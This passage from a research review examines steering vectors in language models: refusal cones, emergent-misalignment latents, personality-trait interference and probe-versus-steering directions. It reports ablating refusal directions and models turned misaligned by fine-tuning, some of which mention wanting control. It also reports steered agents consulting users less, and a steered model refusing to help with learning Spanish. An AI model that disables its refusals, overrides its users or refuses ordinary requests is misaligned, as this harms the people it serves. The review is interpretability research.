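In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to simple factual claims. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and types of animal. They optimised directions so that adding one turns "No" into "Yes" on false statements, and ablating it turns "Yes" into "No" on true statements. For each model and number of dimensions, they drew 64 random directions from the cone and measured how often a correct answer became wrong.

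| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

Only the larger models support five-dimensional cones with little loss, much as with refusal. A single direction already worked at least 98.6% of the time in every model, so the results don't support Yu and colleagues' claim that adding dimensions generally improves the intervention.

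In Qwen2.5 3B, directions from the four-dimensional cone worked 78.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for the two-dimensional cone. A four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, such as the cone between (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₃ + b₄)/√2, so the search probably missed a much better two-dimensional cone. A low score for a cone can therefore reflect a poor search as easily as a limit of the model.

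It is also doubtful that these directions represent truth. The experiment restricted the model's answers to "Yes" and "No", and the correct answer to a true statement was always "Yes". A direction that only makes "Yes" more likely would therefore pass both the addition test and the ablation test. Questions such as "Is it false that Paris is in France?" would distinguish such a direction from one that represents truth, because the statement about Paris is true but the correct answer is "No".

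### How many directions a behaviour needs

The size of a cone measures how many perpendicular directions each produce a behaviour. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) use "steering dimensionality" for a different quantity, the number of directions a researcher must use together to control the behaviour. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if using more directions improves control up to t directions but hardly improves it beyond that.

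The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with up to five directions. One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and different extraction methods gave different directions with comparable control. This agrees with the cone results, because a behaviour can have a steering dimensionality of one and still have many directions that are each enough to control it, as in the single-variable network.

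They also studied refusals unrelated to safety, using a system prompt that told the model to refuse everything, including a request to compare nuclear fission with fusion. Even five directions did not control these refusals reliably. In Llama, adding directions stopped helping after about three, and removing them had little effect. In Qwen, removing them made the answers less coherent. Directions from safety refusals barely affected these refusals.

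Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal. A simpler possibility is that when a model declines to discuss fission because its system prompt says so, suppressing the refusal requires disabling its ability to follow that instruction. This would also help explain the damage to coherence in Qwen. The team also extracted the directions with statistical methods that look for large or common differences in activity, and did not optimise them for their effect, so five other directions might work.

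### Directions that differ in what they produce

Whether two directions have "the same effect" depends on what the experimenter measures. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI chose their ten latents because each raised one overall misalignment score. They then steered GPT-4o with each latent on a broader set of prompts, grouped by kind of misbehaviour, and recorded how often the model showed each kind, which gave a misalignment profile for each latent.

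The ten directions were more similar to each other than random latents are, but they did not all have the same effects. The toxic-persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while the sarcasm latent did increase errors. Several of the other latents also relate to sarcasm or fiction, including ones for sarcastic advice, understatement and scathing reviews.

No fine-tuned model had a profile that matched any single latent. Models trained on insecure code were less misaligned in every category and notably less likely to give wrong answers, but more often mentioned wanting control or violating privacy. Models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong answers made fewer illegal recommendations and gave fewer absurd answers than models trained on obviously wrong ones.

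This makes it unlikely that emergent misalignment consists of turning up one of these ten latents, but it is compatible with a mixture of them. Suppose the toxic-persona latent adds 4 units of illegal advice and no errors, and the sarcasm latent adds 1 unit of illegal advice and 3 of errors. A model with both active would show 5 units of illegal advice and 3 of errors, which matches neither latent's effect alone. Wang and colleagues have some evidence for mixtures. Training on obviously wrong answers activated the latents for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while training on subtly wrong ones activated the latent for understatement. Steering with the latent for sarcasm in fiction produced absurd answers most readily, and the models in which it was most active also gave the most absurd answers. This part of the analysis used only one fine-tuned model per dataset, and the researchers describe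 their understanding of the relationship as limited.

Joad and colleagues similarly found that their 11 refusal directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. Directions derived from requests that assume the model is human made it stress that it is an AI, and directions derived from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied two kinds of prompt that Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses, harmful requests and questions about its own hidden instructions. They added the mean-difference direction for harmful requests while the model responded to the questions about hidden instructions. The model still refused, but its rate of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens as they increased the direction's strength. Random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13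 and 2.16. When they strengthened SAE latents associated with harmful requests on ordinary questions, the model declined to help someone learn Spanish, saying "Learning a language is a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor."

The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect. On harmful requests, adding the direction for questions about hidden instructions increased the rate of phrases like "as a language model" from 0.21 to at most 2.75 per 100 tokens. The direction for harmful requests therefore seems to carry information about wording as well as whether to refuse.

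### Three explanations

When a search finds several directions with the same effect, each may act through a separate mechanism. The directions may instead all feed into a single later variable. Or the additional directions may be a by-product of optimisation, which can exploit routes that the model does not normally use or keep parts of a vector that have no effect.

Repeated searches give some support to the by-product explanation. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes training steering vectors that make a model treat a codename as the thing it stands for, such as "City 12345" for London. It reports that training again on the same model and task with a different random seed gave a vector with low cosine similarity to the first. The trained vectors also had little similarity to the obvious choice, the average activity on "London" minus the average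 activity on the codename.

Gradient descent can find dissimilar vectors with the same effect even if the model has only one direction for the trait. It changes only the parts of a vector that affect the score, so if the search starts from a random vector, the idle parts, which don't affect the score, can remain. If two vectors share an active part of length 1 and have perpendicular idle parts of length 2, their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the search must make the vectors perpendicular, it can do so by adjusting only the idle parts.

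The 2024 code vectors probably include many by-products, because they had to be nearly three times as long as the original to work. But they also worked on prompts other than the one used to find them, so their effect was not specific to a single input. The refusal directions look less artificial. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that changing only the prompt can reduce how strongly a model expresses one of their independent directions, so ordinary inputs can affect it.

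Joad and colleagues' results favour the explanation that the inputs converge. They rebuilt each refusal direction from the SAE latents most associated with refusal, and the rebuilt directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. They conclude that the directions are different combinations of a shared core of latents and others specific to one or a few kinds of refusal. Such combinations would produce the moderate similarities they found between the refusal directions. For example, if half of each direction's squared length lies along a common component and the rest is unrelated, the cosine similarity is 0.5.

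In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made refusal vectors in three ways, by averaging and by two kinds of training, and added them at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they estimated how much every connection between later components contributed to the steered answer, and found that about a tenth of the connections reproduced at least 85% of the effect.

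The sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set for one vector also carried most of the effect of another. A random set twice as large carried less than 10%. Vectors that look different at the steered layer can therefore act through nearly the same later components. This does not prove that they converge on one variable, because separate signals can pass through the same components. Some of these connections may also matter for any steering at that layer, which could be tested by measuring how well they carry a vector for something unrelated, such as humour.

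Khindkar and Povarova considered whether a model refuses harmful requests and questions about its hidden instructions through two separate circuits, or through two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism. They disabled the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents for each kind of refusal at layers 9, 20 and 31 and compared the effects. Disabling the latents for questions about hidden instructions had some effect from layer 9 onward, while disabling those for harmful requests had an effect only from layer 20 onward. They interpret this difference as favouring separate circuits.

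The evidence for this is thin. Two detectors could operate at different depths and still lead to the same refusal mechanism. At layer 31, disabling the latents for harmful requests also weakened refusals to reveal hidden instructions, as one would expect if the two had converged by then. The test used 10 to 20 prompts of each kind. At layer 20, the latents for hidden instructions had an effect of 0.20 on their own category, on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.55, so the effect may have been zero.

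### A test that separates them

To test whether a new direction is only a by-product of the search, a researcher can record the unmodified model's projection on it when the model shows the trait and when it does not. If the model uses the direction, the projection should differ between these cases on prompts not used in the search, and steering should work at doses that keep the projection within the range seen in the unmodified model. A difference in projection alone doesn't show that the model uses the direction, because a component that has no effect on the model's normal output can also track the trait.

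To tell whether two directions feed into one mechanism or act through separate ones, a researcher must intervene at a later layer. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are perpendicular unit directions, the state has a projection of 1 on each, and the strength of the trait is 2. In a convergent network, a later variable s is the sum of the two projections, and all the trait's behaviours depend on s. In a separate network, a later variable u copies the projection on r₁, another variable w copies the projection on r₂, and each behaviour adds u and w separately. The researcher steers along one direction while holding s or u at the value it had without steering.

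| Network | Add 3r₁ | Add 3r₂ | Add 3r₁, later variable fixed | Add 3r₂, same variable fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent (s fixed) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate (u fixed) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Steering alone gives the same result whether or not r₁ and r₂ act through the same variable. Fixing the variable that r₁ acts through distinguishes the two cases, because it blocks the effect of r₂ only if r₂ also acts through that variable.

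In a real model nobody knows the later variable in advance, but the change that steering causes at later layers is a reasonable candidate. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors trained to improve a model's reasoning, compared such changes. Vectors added at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved performance by similar amounts, but the change that the last-layer vector made to the final state had a cosine similarity of about 0.21 to the changes made by vectors at earlier layers. The study concludes that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. Comparing the vectors themselves is less informative. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer, a vector from one set of questions was not aligned with the vectors from the other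 sets but still worked on one of those sets.

Where the directions converge also matters. All routes to a refusal eventually affect the same few words, so any two refusal directions will converge at the output, if not before. For a broad trait, convergence is evidence of a single feature only if it happens before the route divides into separate behaviours. One could test this on the toxic-persona and sarcasm latents by blocking the later change that the toxic-persona latent causes, steering with the sarcasm latent, and scoring illegal recommendations and factual errors separately. If the illegal recommendations stopped while the factual errors continued, the two latents would share a route to illegal recommendations but not to factual errors.

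## Measurements of side effects on other traits

Most steering experiments measure only the trait the researcher wants to change. Changes in other traits, called off-target effects, are also evidence about what the direction does. If a direction controls sycophancy alone, adding it should make a model flatter people more and leave its honesty, humour and arithmetic roughly unchanged. If the direction selects a persona, many traits should change together in a way that fits some character, such as a con man who is charming, dishonest and unconcerned about the law.

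Strong steering can also change many traits at once by damaging the model's output. One check is to subtract the direction as well as add it. Adding a con-man direction should raise charm and lower honesty, and subtracting it should do the reverse, whereas damage makes answers worse either way. Another check is to measure abilities that have little to do with character, such as reasoning.

*SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of side effects in three models, reports that suppressing refusal consistently worsened social behaviours such as sycophancy but left reasoning largely intact, so general damage to the models does not fully explain the change. However, social behaviours and normative judgment showed the largest side effects whichever behaviour the researchers steered. They may be easy to disturb, so the result is weak evidence for a specific link between refusal and sycophancy.

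*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a clearer case of traits changing together. The researchers built vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and tool use, and all five mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential to the user. The persistence vector changed the autonomy score by d = 1.29 but the persistence score by 0.52. Without steering, 78% of the agent's 67 tool calls were questions to the user. With the autonomy vector, 5% of 111 calls were questions and 48% ran code. With the tool-use vector, 6% of 213 calls were questions and 88% were web searches.

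Both vectors seem to make the agent consult the user less, but they differ in what it does instead. This suggests a shared variable plus some trait-specific effects. However, overlapping measures may partly explain why the traits change together. An agent that searches the web when it would otherwise have asked a question probably scores as more autonomous, less deferential and more inclined to use tools because of that one change.

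### Interference among the Big Five traits

The Big Five model in psychology describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, tested whether steering can change these traits independently. They built a vector for each trait in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and asked the steered models interview-style questions. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. They measured a vector's effect on a trait as the average rating with the vector added minus the average with it subtracted, so the effect can't exceed 4 points.

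Llama's openness vector raised openness by 3.1 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. The five vectors had substantial cosine similarities with one another, so Bhandari and colleagues tried five ways of reducing the overlap. The table shows the effects in Llama after the strictest method, which made all five vectors perpendicular to each other without favouring any of them.

| Trait rated | Openness vector | Conscientiousness vector | Extraversion vector | Agreeableness vector | Neuroticism vector |
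|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | 2.89 | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | 3.00 | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 3.67 | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | 3.25 |

Every vector still moved at least one other trait by 2.5 points or more. Perpendicular vectors can have such side effects because several of them can overlap with one direction that the model reads, as in the refusal cones, and later layers can mix directions that start out separate.

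Eighteen of the 20 off-target effects in the table have the signs we would expect if every vector moved the model along one axis from an unpleasant personality to a pleasant one. Bhandari and colleagues similarly describe movement along a broader social axis. Both exceptions involve conscientiousness and extraversion, which moved in opposite directions.

Another method, which removes overlaps one vector at a time, produced narrower side effects for one trait in Llama. The conscientiousness vector moved openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by 0.22 points or less, though it raised extraversion by 2.33. Steering therefore does not always affect every other trait strongly, but this vector also lowered conscientiousness by 3 points instead of raising it. Bhandari and colleagues report that the method destroyed the meaning of some vectors.

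Comparing a bundle of traits with how those traits vary among people is one way to test whether the bundle makes psychological sense. In the Big Two model of human personality, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism form one cluster, and extraversion and openness form another. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered each Big Five trait in 13 models at ten doses and found that most outputs remained fluent. They also checked whether four pairs of traits varied together as the Big Two model predicts. About 46% of the cases matched, and no model matched on all four pairs. Agreeableness and conscientiousness had the expected relationship in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness had it in only one.

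A single pleasant–unpleasant axis would also produce all four of these relationships, because the test compares only traits within the same cluster. The failures are therefore evidence against a single axis as a general explanation, as well as against a human-like pair of clusters. The matches also do not show that the off-target effects were large, because Blas and colleagues measured interference with correlations, which show how steadily another trait changes with the dose, not how far.

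*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found more separation. It describes its ten vectors, two for each dimension, as approximately perpendicular. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness, but this is weak evidence of separation if an extraversion vector can raise agreeableness by itself. A better test was adding "outgoing" and subtracting "compassionate", which kept extraversion high and reduced agreeableness. The two traits can therefore be controlled separately when a second vector corrects for the first. The paper also found an overlap between "nervous" and "careless", which Feng and colleagues think comes from text that describes anxious people as inattentive or clumsy. A bundle of traits can make psychological sense because of such text, without belonging to any particular persona.

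### How measurement creates false bundles

The judge may have produced some of the interference in the Big Five table. All the entries are multiples of a tenth for the openness vector, a ninth for the conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors, and an eighth for the extraversion and neuroticism vectors. These denominators match the number of questions on each trait in the standard 44-question Big Five Inventory, so the judge seems to have rated all five traits from answers to questions about the steered trait. Someone's enthusiasm for new ideas is poor evidence of agreeableness, so the judge may have relied on the general tone of the answers. Each figure would also rest on only eight to ten questions.

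A high dose can also hide differences in how strongly a vector affects each trait. A low dose might raise openness by 1 point and agreeableness by 0.2, but a high enough dose would push both to the end of the scale, making the vector look equally strong on both. This is a concern for changes of about 3 points when the largest possible change is 4.

Steering can also damage the text in ways that look like a change of personality. After Bhandari and colleagues made Llama's trait vectors perpendicular to each other, fluency was about 4.4 when they added the openness vector and 2.8 when they subtracted it. A judge might rate the author of broken sentences as less conscientious and more neurotic, which would produce the same bundle of trait changes. Taking the difference between the average scores for adding and subtracting a vector removes the effect of this damage only if the damage is equal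 in both cases.

Overlapping trait descriptions produce overlapping vectors, even before any steering takes place. If the descriptions of "agreeable" and "extraverted" both mention warmth, the model will write warm text for both, and the two vectors will share a warmth component. If the judge uses the same descriptions, warmth will also raise both trait scores. A researcher can test for this by scoring more concrete behaviours, such as whether the model concedes a point in an argument or suggests inviting more people to dinner.

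Measuring only the target trait can also miss a side effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, asked Llama-3.1-8B what it would do with six bags of mixed groceries. The unsteered model chose to organise them. Two vectors meant to reduce organisation, applied at the same layer and dose, both made it leave the groceries in their bags. With one vector, the model explained that it preferred spontaneity and flexibility, while with the other it said that it was not in the mood and that searching through the bags later was no big deal.

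Liu and colleagues describe one case as trait drift because the model makes the intended choice but shows apathy instead of the intended disposition. They built one kind of vector from written reasons for each choice and another from the final answers. Across 20 behaviours, the two kinds had an average cosine similarity of 0.37. The comparison may make the vectors built from reasons look better than they are, because a vector built from texts that praise spontaneity could make the model use the same words without changing why it chooses.

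### Steering two traits together

Zeng and colleagues steered two traits at once to see whether one vector would interfere with the other. In Qwen3-8B, they tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general style and personality traits from their 53-trait audit, adding both vectors at layer 20 with a dose of 2.5 each. They compared each trait's score with its maximum score when steered alone.

A pair counted as combined if both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither lost more than 20 points. It had one winner if one trait scored at least 50 and the other lost more than 20 points, and it collapsed if both lost more than 20. The last two definitions overlap slightly. For example, a pair whose scores fall from 95 to 60 and from 90 to 30 fits both. The default traits in the table are the audit's natural traits, which the model already expresses strongly.

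| Pair | Number of pairs | Combined | One winner | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two default traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

All 40 collapses involved two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues describe a default trait as an anchor that can suppress its partner but does not collapse with it. This follows partly from the definition, which limits how much a default trait can gain from its own vector. If a default trait scores 90 without steering and 95 with its vector, a second vector that cancels the first one's effect lowers the score by only 5 points. A steerable trait that had risen from 20 to 85 would lose 65. A default trait can lose more than 20 points only if the second vector pushes it below its unsteered score. The result also depends on only three default traits, because each of the 51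 pairs in the first two rows includes at least one of them.

The collapses may come from how far the two vectors together move the model's state, rather than from a conflict between the traits. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length move the state 1.41 times as far as either alone, and two that point the same way move it twice as far. At the maximum dose, the extra distance might be enough to disrupt both traits. Pairing each trait vector with a random vector of the same length as its partner would show how many of the 40 collapses come from distance alone.

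Successful combinations are also ambiguous. A single rude joke could score highly for both "sarcastic" and "impolite", so two traits with similar descriptions can combine successfully even if a single disposition in the model produces both.

The order of steering can also matter. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that applies two vectors in sequence to control traits called power and coordination. The trait steered second remained easy to control, but the second vector severely affected the trait steered first. Order makes no difference when both vectors are simply added at one layer, because h + a + b = h + b + a. This kind of interference can therefore come from the steering method, in which case it is weak evidence about how the model represents the traits.

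Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, combined vectors for writing preferences, such as formal tone or rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They tried five ways of adding two vectors, and average trait expression was 16 to 40 points lower, out of 100, than when they steered one trait at a time. In Llama, removing the overlap between the vectors reduced trait expression the least, by 15.7 points, but coherence was 56, below their threshold of 75. With four vectors, most methods produced little or none of the requested style.

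### Transfer to other tasks

A vector that controls a trait in general should work in situations unlike those used to build it. Subbiah and colleagues used short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, to build and tune vectors for 36 writing preferences. They then applied the same vectors when the models wrote summaries and emails.

Vectors for styles such as bullet points, step-by-step structure, and formal and informal tone worked well on the short questions in both models. Those for rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the least effective. The strongest vectors mostly produced styles that affect the whole answer and resemble habits chat models already have, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines.

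Styles that worked on the short questions did not reliably work in the writing tasks. Second-person narration and a structure of headers and sub-headers transferred poorly in both models, and more styles lost strength in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a distinctive style is less natural in summaries because they are more impersonal. Tweet style, by contrast, was among the ten weakest on the short questions but became much stronger in the writing tasks in both models. This may be because a summary is already close to a tweet in form, or because a style that started weak had more room to strengthen.

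The size of these changes is uncertain because the judge also changed between tasks. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. A stricter judge could explain a fall in scores, but is less likely to explain why scores rose for some styles and fell for others.

Liu and colleagues had better results with a narrower test. They built vectors from scenarios in which the model chose what it would do itself, then applied them when the model gave everyday advice, advised on a task or completed a task. Each scenario offered two reasonable options. Averaged over seven models, switching from the negative to the positive dose moved the share of choices for one option by 79.6 percentage points in the original setting, 71.6 for everyday advice, 73.8 for task advice and 67.4 for completing tasks.

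Transfer may be easier in this test because the vector only has to shift a choice between two options in the prompt, whereas keeping up a style through a whole summary requires more of the model. Together, the two results are compatible with a direction that carries a general preference but cannot produce the behaviour in every task. A sycophancy vector that works on questions about essays should therefore also be tested on tasks such as code review before anyone concludes that it controls sycophancy in general.

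### Controls for side effects

A random direction is the simplest control, but it can also have effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a random vector in an OLMo model lowered the rate of outputs in a category labelled SOCIAL by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest doses. At the highest dose, the trained direction raised the rate by 33.9 points relative to the random one when the researchers added it, and lowered it by 24.9 when they subtracted it. The trained direction clearly had a larger effect, but an off-target effect of 7 points could have come from almost any vector. One random vector cannot show how much such effects vary, so a study needs many.

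*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared mean-difference vectors with three stricter controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with the trait labels shuffled, and vectors that disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction, while all three controls were near zero. Each comparison used only 20 control vectors, and the results concern the target behaviour, but the same controls would be just as useful for measuring side effects. If vectors with shuffled labels also made a model less agreeable and more neurotic, those changes would be weak evidence about the trait.

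Researchers should also compare vectors at matched doses. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that the intended effect and the side effects generally rise together with steering strength. One vector can therefore appear to have more side effects only because it has a stronger effect on its target. Researchers can match the vectors on that effect or set the same limit on side effects for both.

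*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compares steering an ordinary model away from a trait with adding the trait's vector during fine-tuning, which is meant to stop the model from learning the trait. The ordinary models started with trait expression of 4 to 34%, whereas fine-tuning without steering raised it to 89 to 100%. The researchers could not match the two methods on trait expression, so a difference in their side effects may partly reflect the different levels of the trait.

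Matching doses does not remove errors in the vector itself. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating the mean-difference refusal direction cut Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating an optimised direction cut it only to 56.7. Part of a side effect can therefore come from how the direction was estimated rather than from the trait.

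To test whether a direction switches the model to a different persona, a researcher could predict that persona's other traits in advance. For a supposed con-man direction, the researcher would instruct the unsteered model to play a con man and score it on about 20 traits, including some with no obvious connection to dishonesty. If the direction selects that persona, the steered model should match these scores more closely than models steered with random or shuffled-label vectors at a matched dose do. It should also match the con man's scores more closely than those of other dishonest characters, such as a corrupt official or a spy. If it matches every dishonest character equally well, the direction is more likely to control dishonesty than to select a particular persona.

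## Measurements of untouched and fine-tuned models

Steering and ablation change a model's internal activity h to see what follows. Kupfermann and Weiss's first test of a command neuron was a recording, taken while the animal performed the behaviour on its own. The equivalent for a trait direction v is to run the model without intervention and check whether the projection v·h is higher when the model flatters someone than when it doesn't. Researchers can also record the projection before and after training that gives the model the trait. If adding v makes a model malicious, but v·h doesn't change when the model turns malicious on its own or through training, then that malice probably comes from something other than v.

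### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

A probe is a direction that a researcher uses only for reading. The researcher computes w·h for many texts and checks whether texts with some property score higher than texts without it. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the property scores above a random text without it. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance.

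Researchers often steer with whichever direction reads best. To find out whether this is a good choice, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, scaled to length one

Here d is the mean difference. Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much the entries of the state vary, separately and together, among texts with the same label. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and w points in nearly the same direction as d. When λ is small, w tilts away from directions in which the states vary for reasons unrelated to the property, which makes it a better classifier.

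A small example shows why different members of this family can be best for reading and for steering. Suppose the state, h, consists of two numbers. Flattery, t, is 0 in half the texts and 1 in the other half. Informality, n, is normally distributed across texts with mean 0 and variance 1. Flattery adds t to the first number and informality adds n to both, so h = (t + n, n).

The mean difference between flattering and plain texts is (1, 0), but the best probe for flattery is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the informality and leaves t. In this example the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1).

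| λ | Direction before scaling | AUROC for flattery | Vector that raises flattery by 6 | Its effect on informality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (1, −1) | 1.00 | (3, −3) | −3 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.92 | (4, −2) | −2 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.76 | (6, 0) | 0 |

The probe's second entry cancels the effect of informality when the researcher reads flattery from the state, but lowers informality when the researcher adds the probe to the state. The mean difference measures flattery less accurately because informality affects its score, but it is the only direction that changes flattery alone. The model has a single flattery variable in both cases.

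Sadeghi and Becker give the general relation that Σₕw points along d, where w is the best classifier and Σₕ is the covariance of all the states, with both labels together. In the example, Σₕ has the rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by w = (1, −1) gives (0.25, 0), which points along d = (1, 0). The probe and the mean difference therefore describe the same difference between the two groups of texts. Their directions will differ in almost any model whose states also vary for other reasons, so an angle between them is not evidence of two features.

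Sadeghi and Becker tested this on versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The two properties they used were the truthfulness of answers to questions about common misconceptions and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. A direction could appear to steer better just by disturbing the model more, so they measured how much each direction changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences and compared them all at the same level of disturbance.

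In all six combinations of model and property, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions were much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. Across ten depths in each model, steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference barely steered truthfulness. In 55 of the 60, the best ranges for reading and steering did not overlap. These combinations share three models and two properties, so they are far from independent.

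They also checked how much of the gap a single steering direction could explain, assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour. Directions near the best probe had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and at equal disturbance they could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so they should steer much less. This assumption correctly predicted the position of the best steering directions in all six combinations.

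For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, one intermediate direction steered 1.29 and 1.51 times as strongly as the mean difference, more than the 1.12 and 1.19 the account predicted. Something perpendicular to the mean difference was apparently also affecting sentiment. But in the main experiment the probe used long extracts from reviews, while steering used short prompts made from their opening words. When both used the same texts, the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, so the evidence for a second component comes largely from Qwen.

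Truthfulness and sentiment are not persona traits, and the steering scores measure word probabilities rather than the model's finished answers. Still, the results affect how to interpret a failed recording test. A persona vector is a mean difference, so it may steer well but predict poorly which individual answers will show the trait. Averages over many answers are a fairer test, because unrelated variation such as informality tends to cancel. The result also depends on which tokens are scored. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their directions to the last token of each text, and when they scored every token and kept the highest score, the AUROC for truthfulness fell by 0.05 to 0.10.

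### Knowing that a name is fake and refusing to answer

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) reports a wider gap between what a probe can detect and what the model does. When asked about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, Gemma 2 2B invented an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe on its internal state separated questions about fake names from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1. The model apparently had the information it needed but still made up answers.

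The team then built one direction for detecting and another for controlling, and measured the angle between them. They took both from the model's output weights, which have a row for each word or word piece. Each row gives the direction in the residual stream that makes that word or piece more likely. For detection, they averaged the rows of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident openings such as "The" and "Paris". For control, they used refusal words such as "cannot" minus compliant words such as "Yes". The cosine similarity was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the four instruction-tuned models they tested.

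The similarity could come from the word lists Galeone and colleagues chose, which overlap. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", while "It" is promoted by one and opposed by the other. If all the rows were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine similarity of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues argue that a figure produced by the choice of words would not have been so consistent across models with different vocabularies, but the same lists would give about the same figure in any model with such rows. This could also explain why Gemma 2 2B had nearly identical values before and after instruction tuning, 0.1197 and 0.1200. The small departure from a right angle is therefore weak evidence about how the models know or refuse things.

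A second detector, the mean difference in activity between fake and real names, does not depend on word lists. It also separated the names perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.06, and adding it made the model refuse less. The two detectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with each other. Evidently, many different directions can separate the same two groups, so there is no single "detecting direction" whose angle could be measured.

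The researchers used formatting as a comparison case. Gemma puts code-fence marks around JSON unless told otherwise. They subtracted the output-weight row for the fence from the row for an opening brace. The resulting vector distinguished fenced from unfenced JSON, and adding it removed the fences from every answer, which none of 100 random directions did. Because the same vector both detects and controls the format, the angle between detecting and controlling is zero. But a direction built from the model's activity on the two formats was nearly perpendicular to that vector. The researchers concluded that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered, and proposed testing whether the controlling direction also detects the behaviour. The controlling direction for formatting did so with an AUROC close to 1, while the refusal direction reached only about 0.7 for hallucination.

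In the hallucination comparison, however, the detectors pick up whether the name in the question is fake or real, whereas the controlling direction makes the model decline to answer. Gemma answers most of the fake-name questions, so there is no reason to expect a direction for declining to be high on all of them. A better test would use only fake names and compare the questions Gemma declined with those for which it invented an answer. Similarly, testing whether a direction tracks flattery requires comparing flattering answers with plain answers to similar prompts, because comparing prompts that invite flattery with prompts that don't tests whether the direction tracks the invitation.

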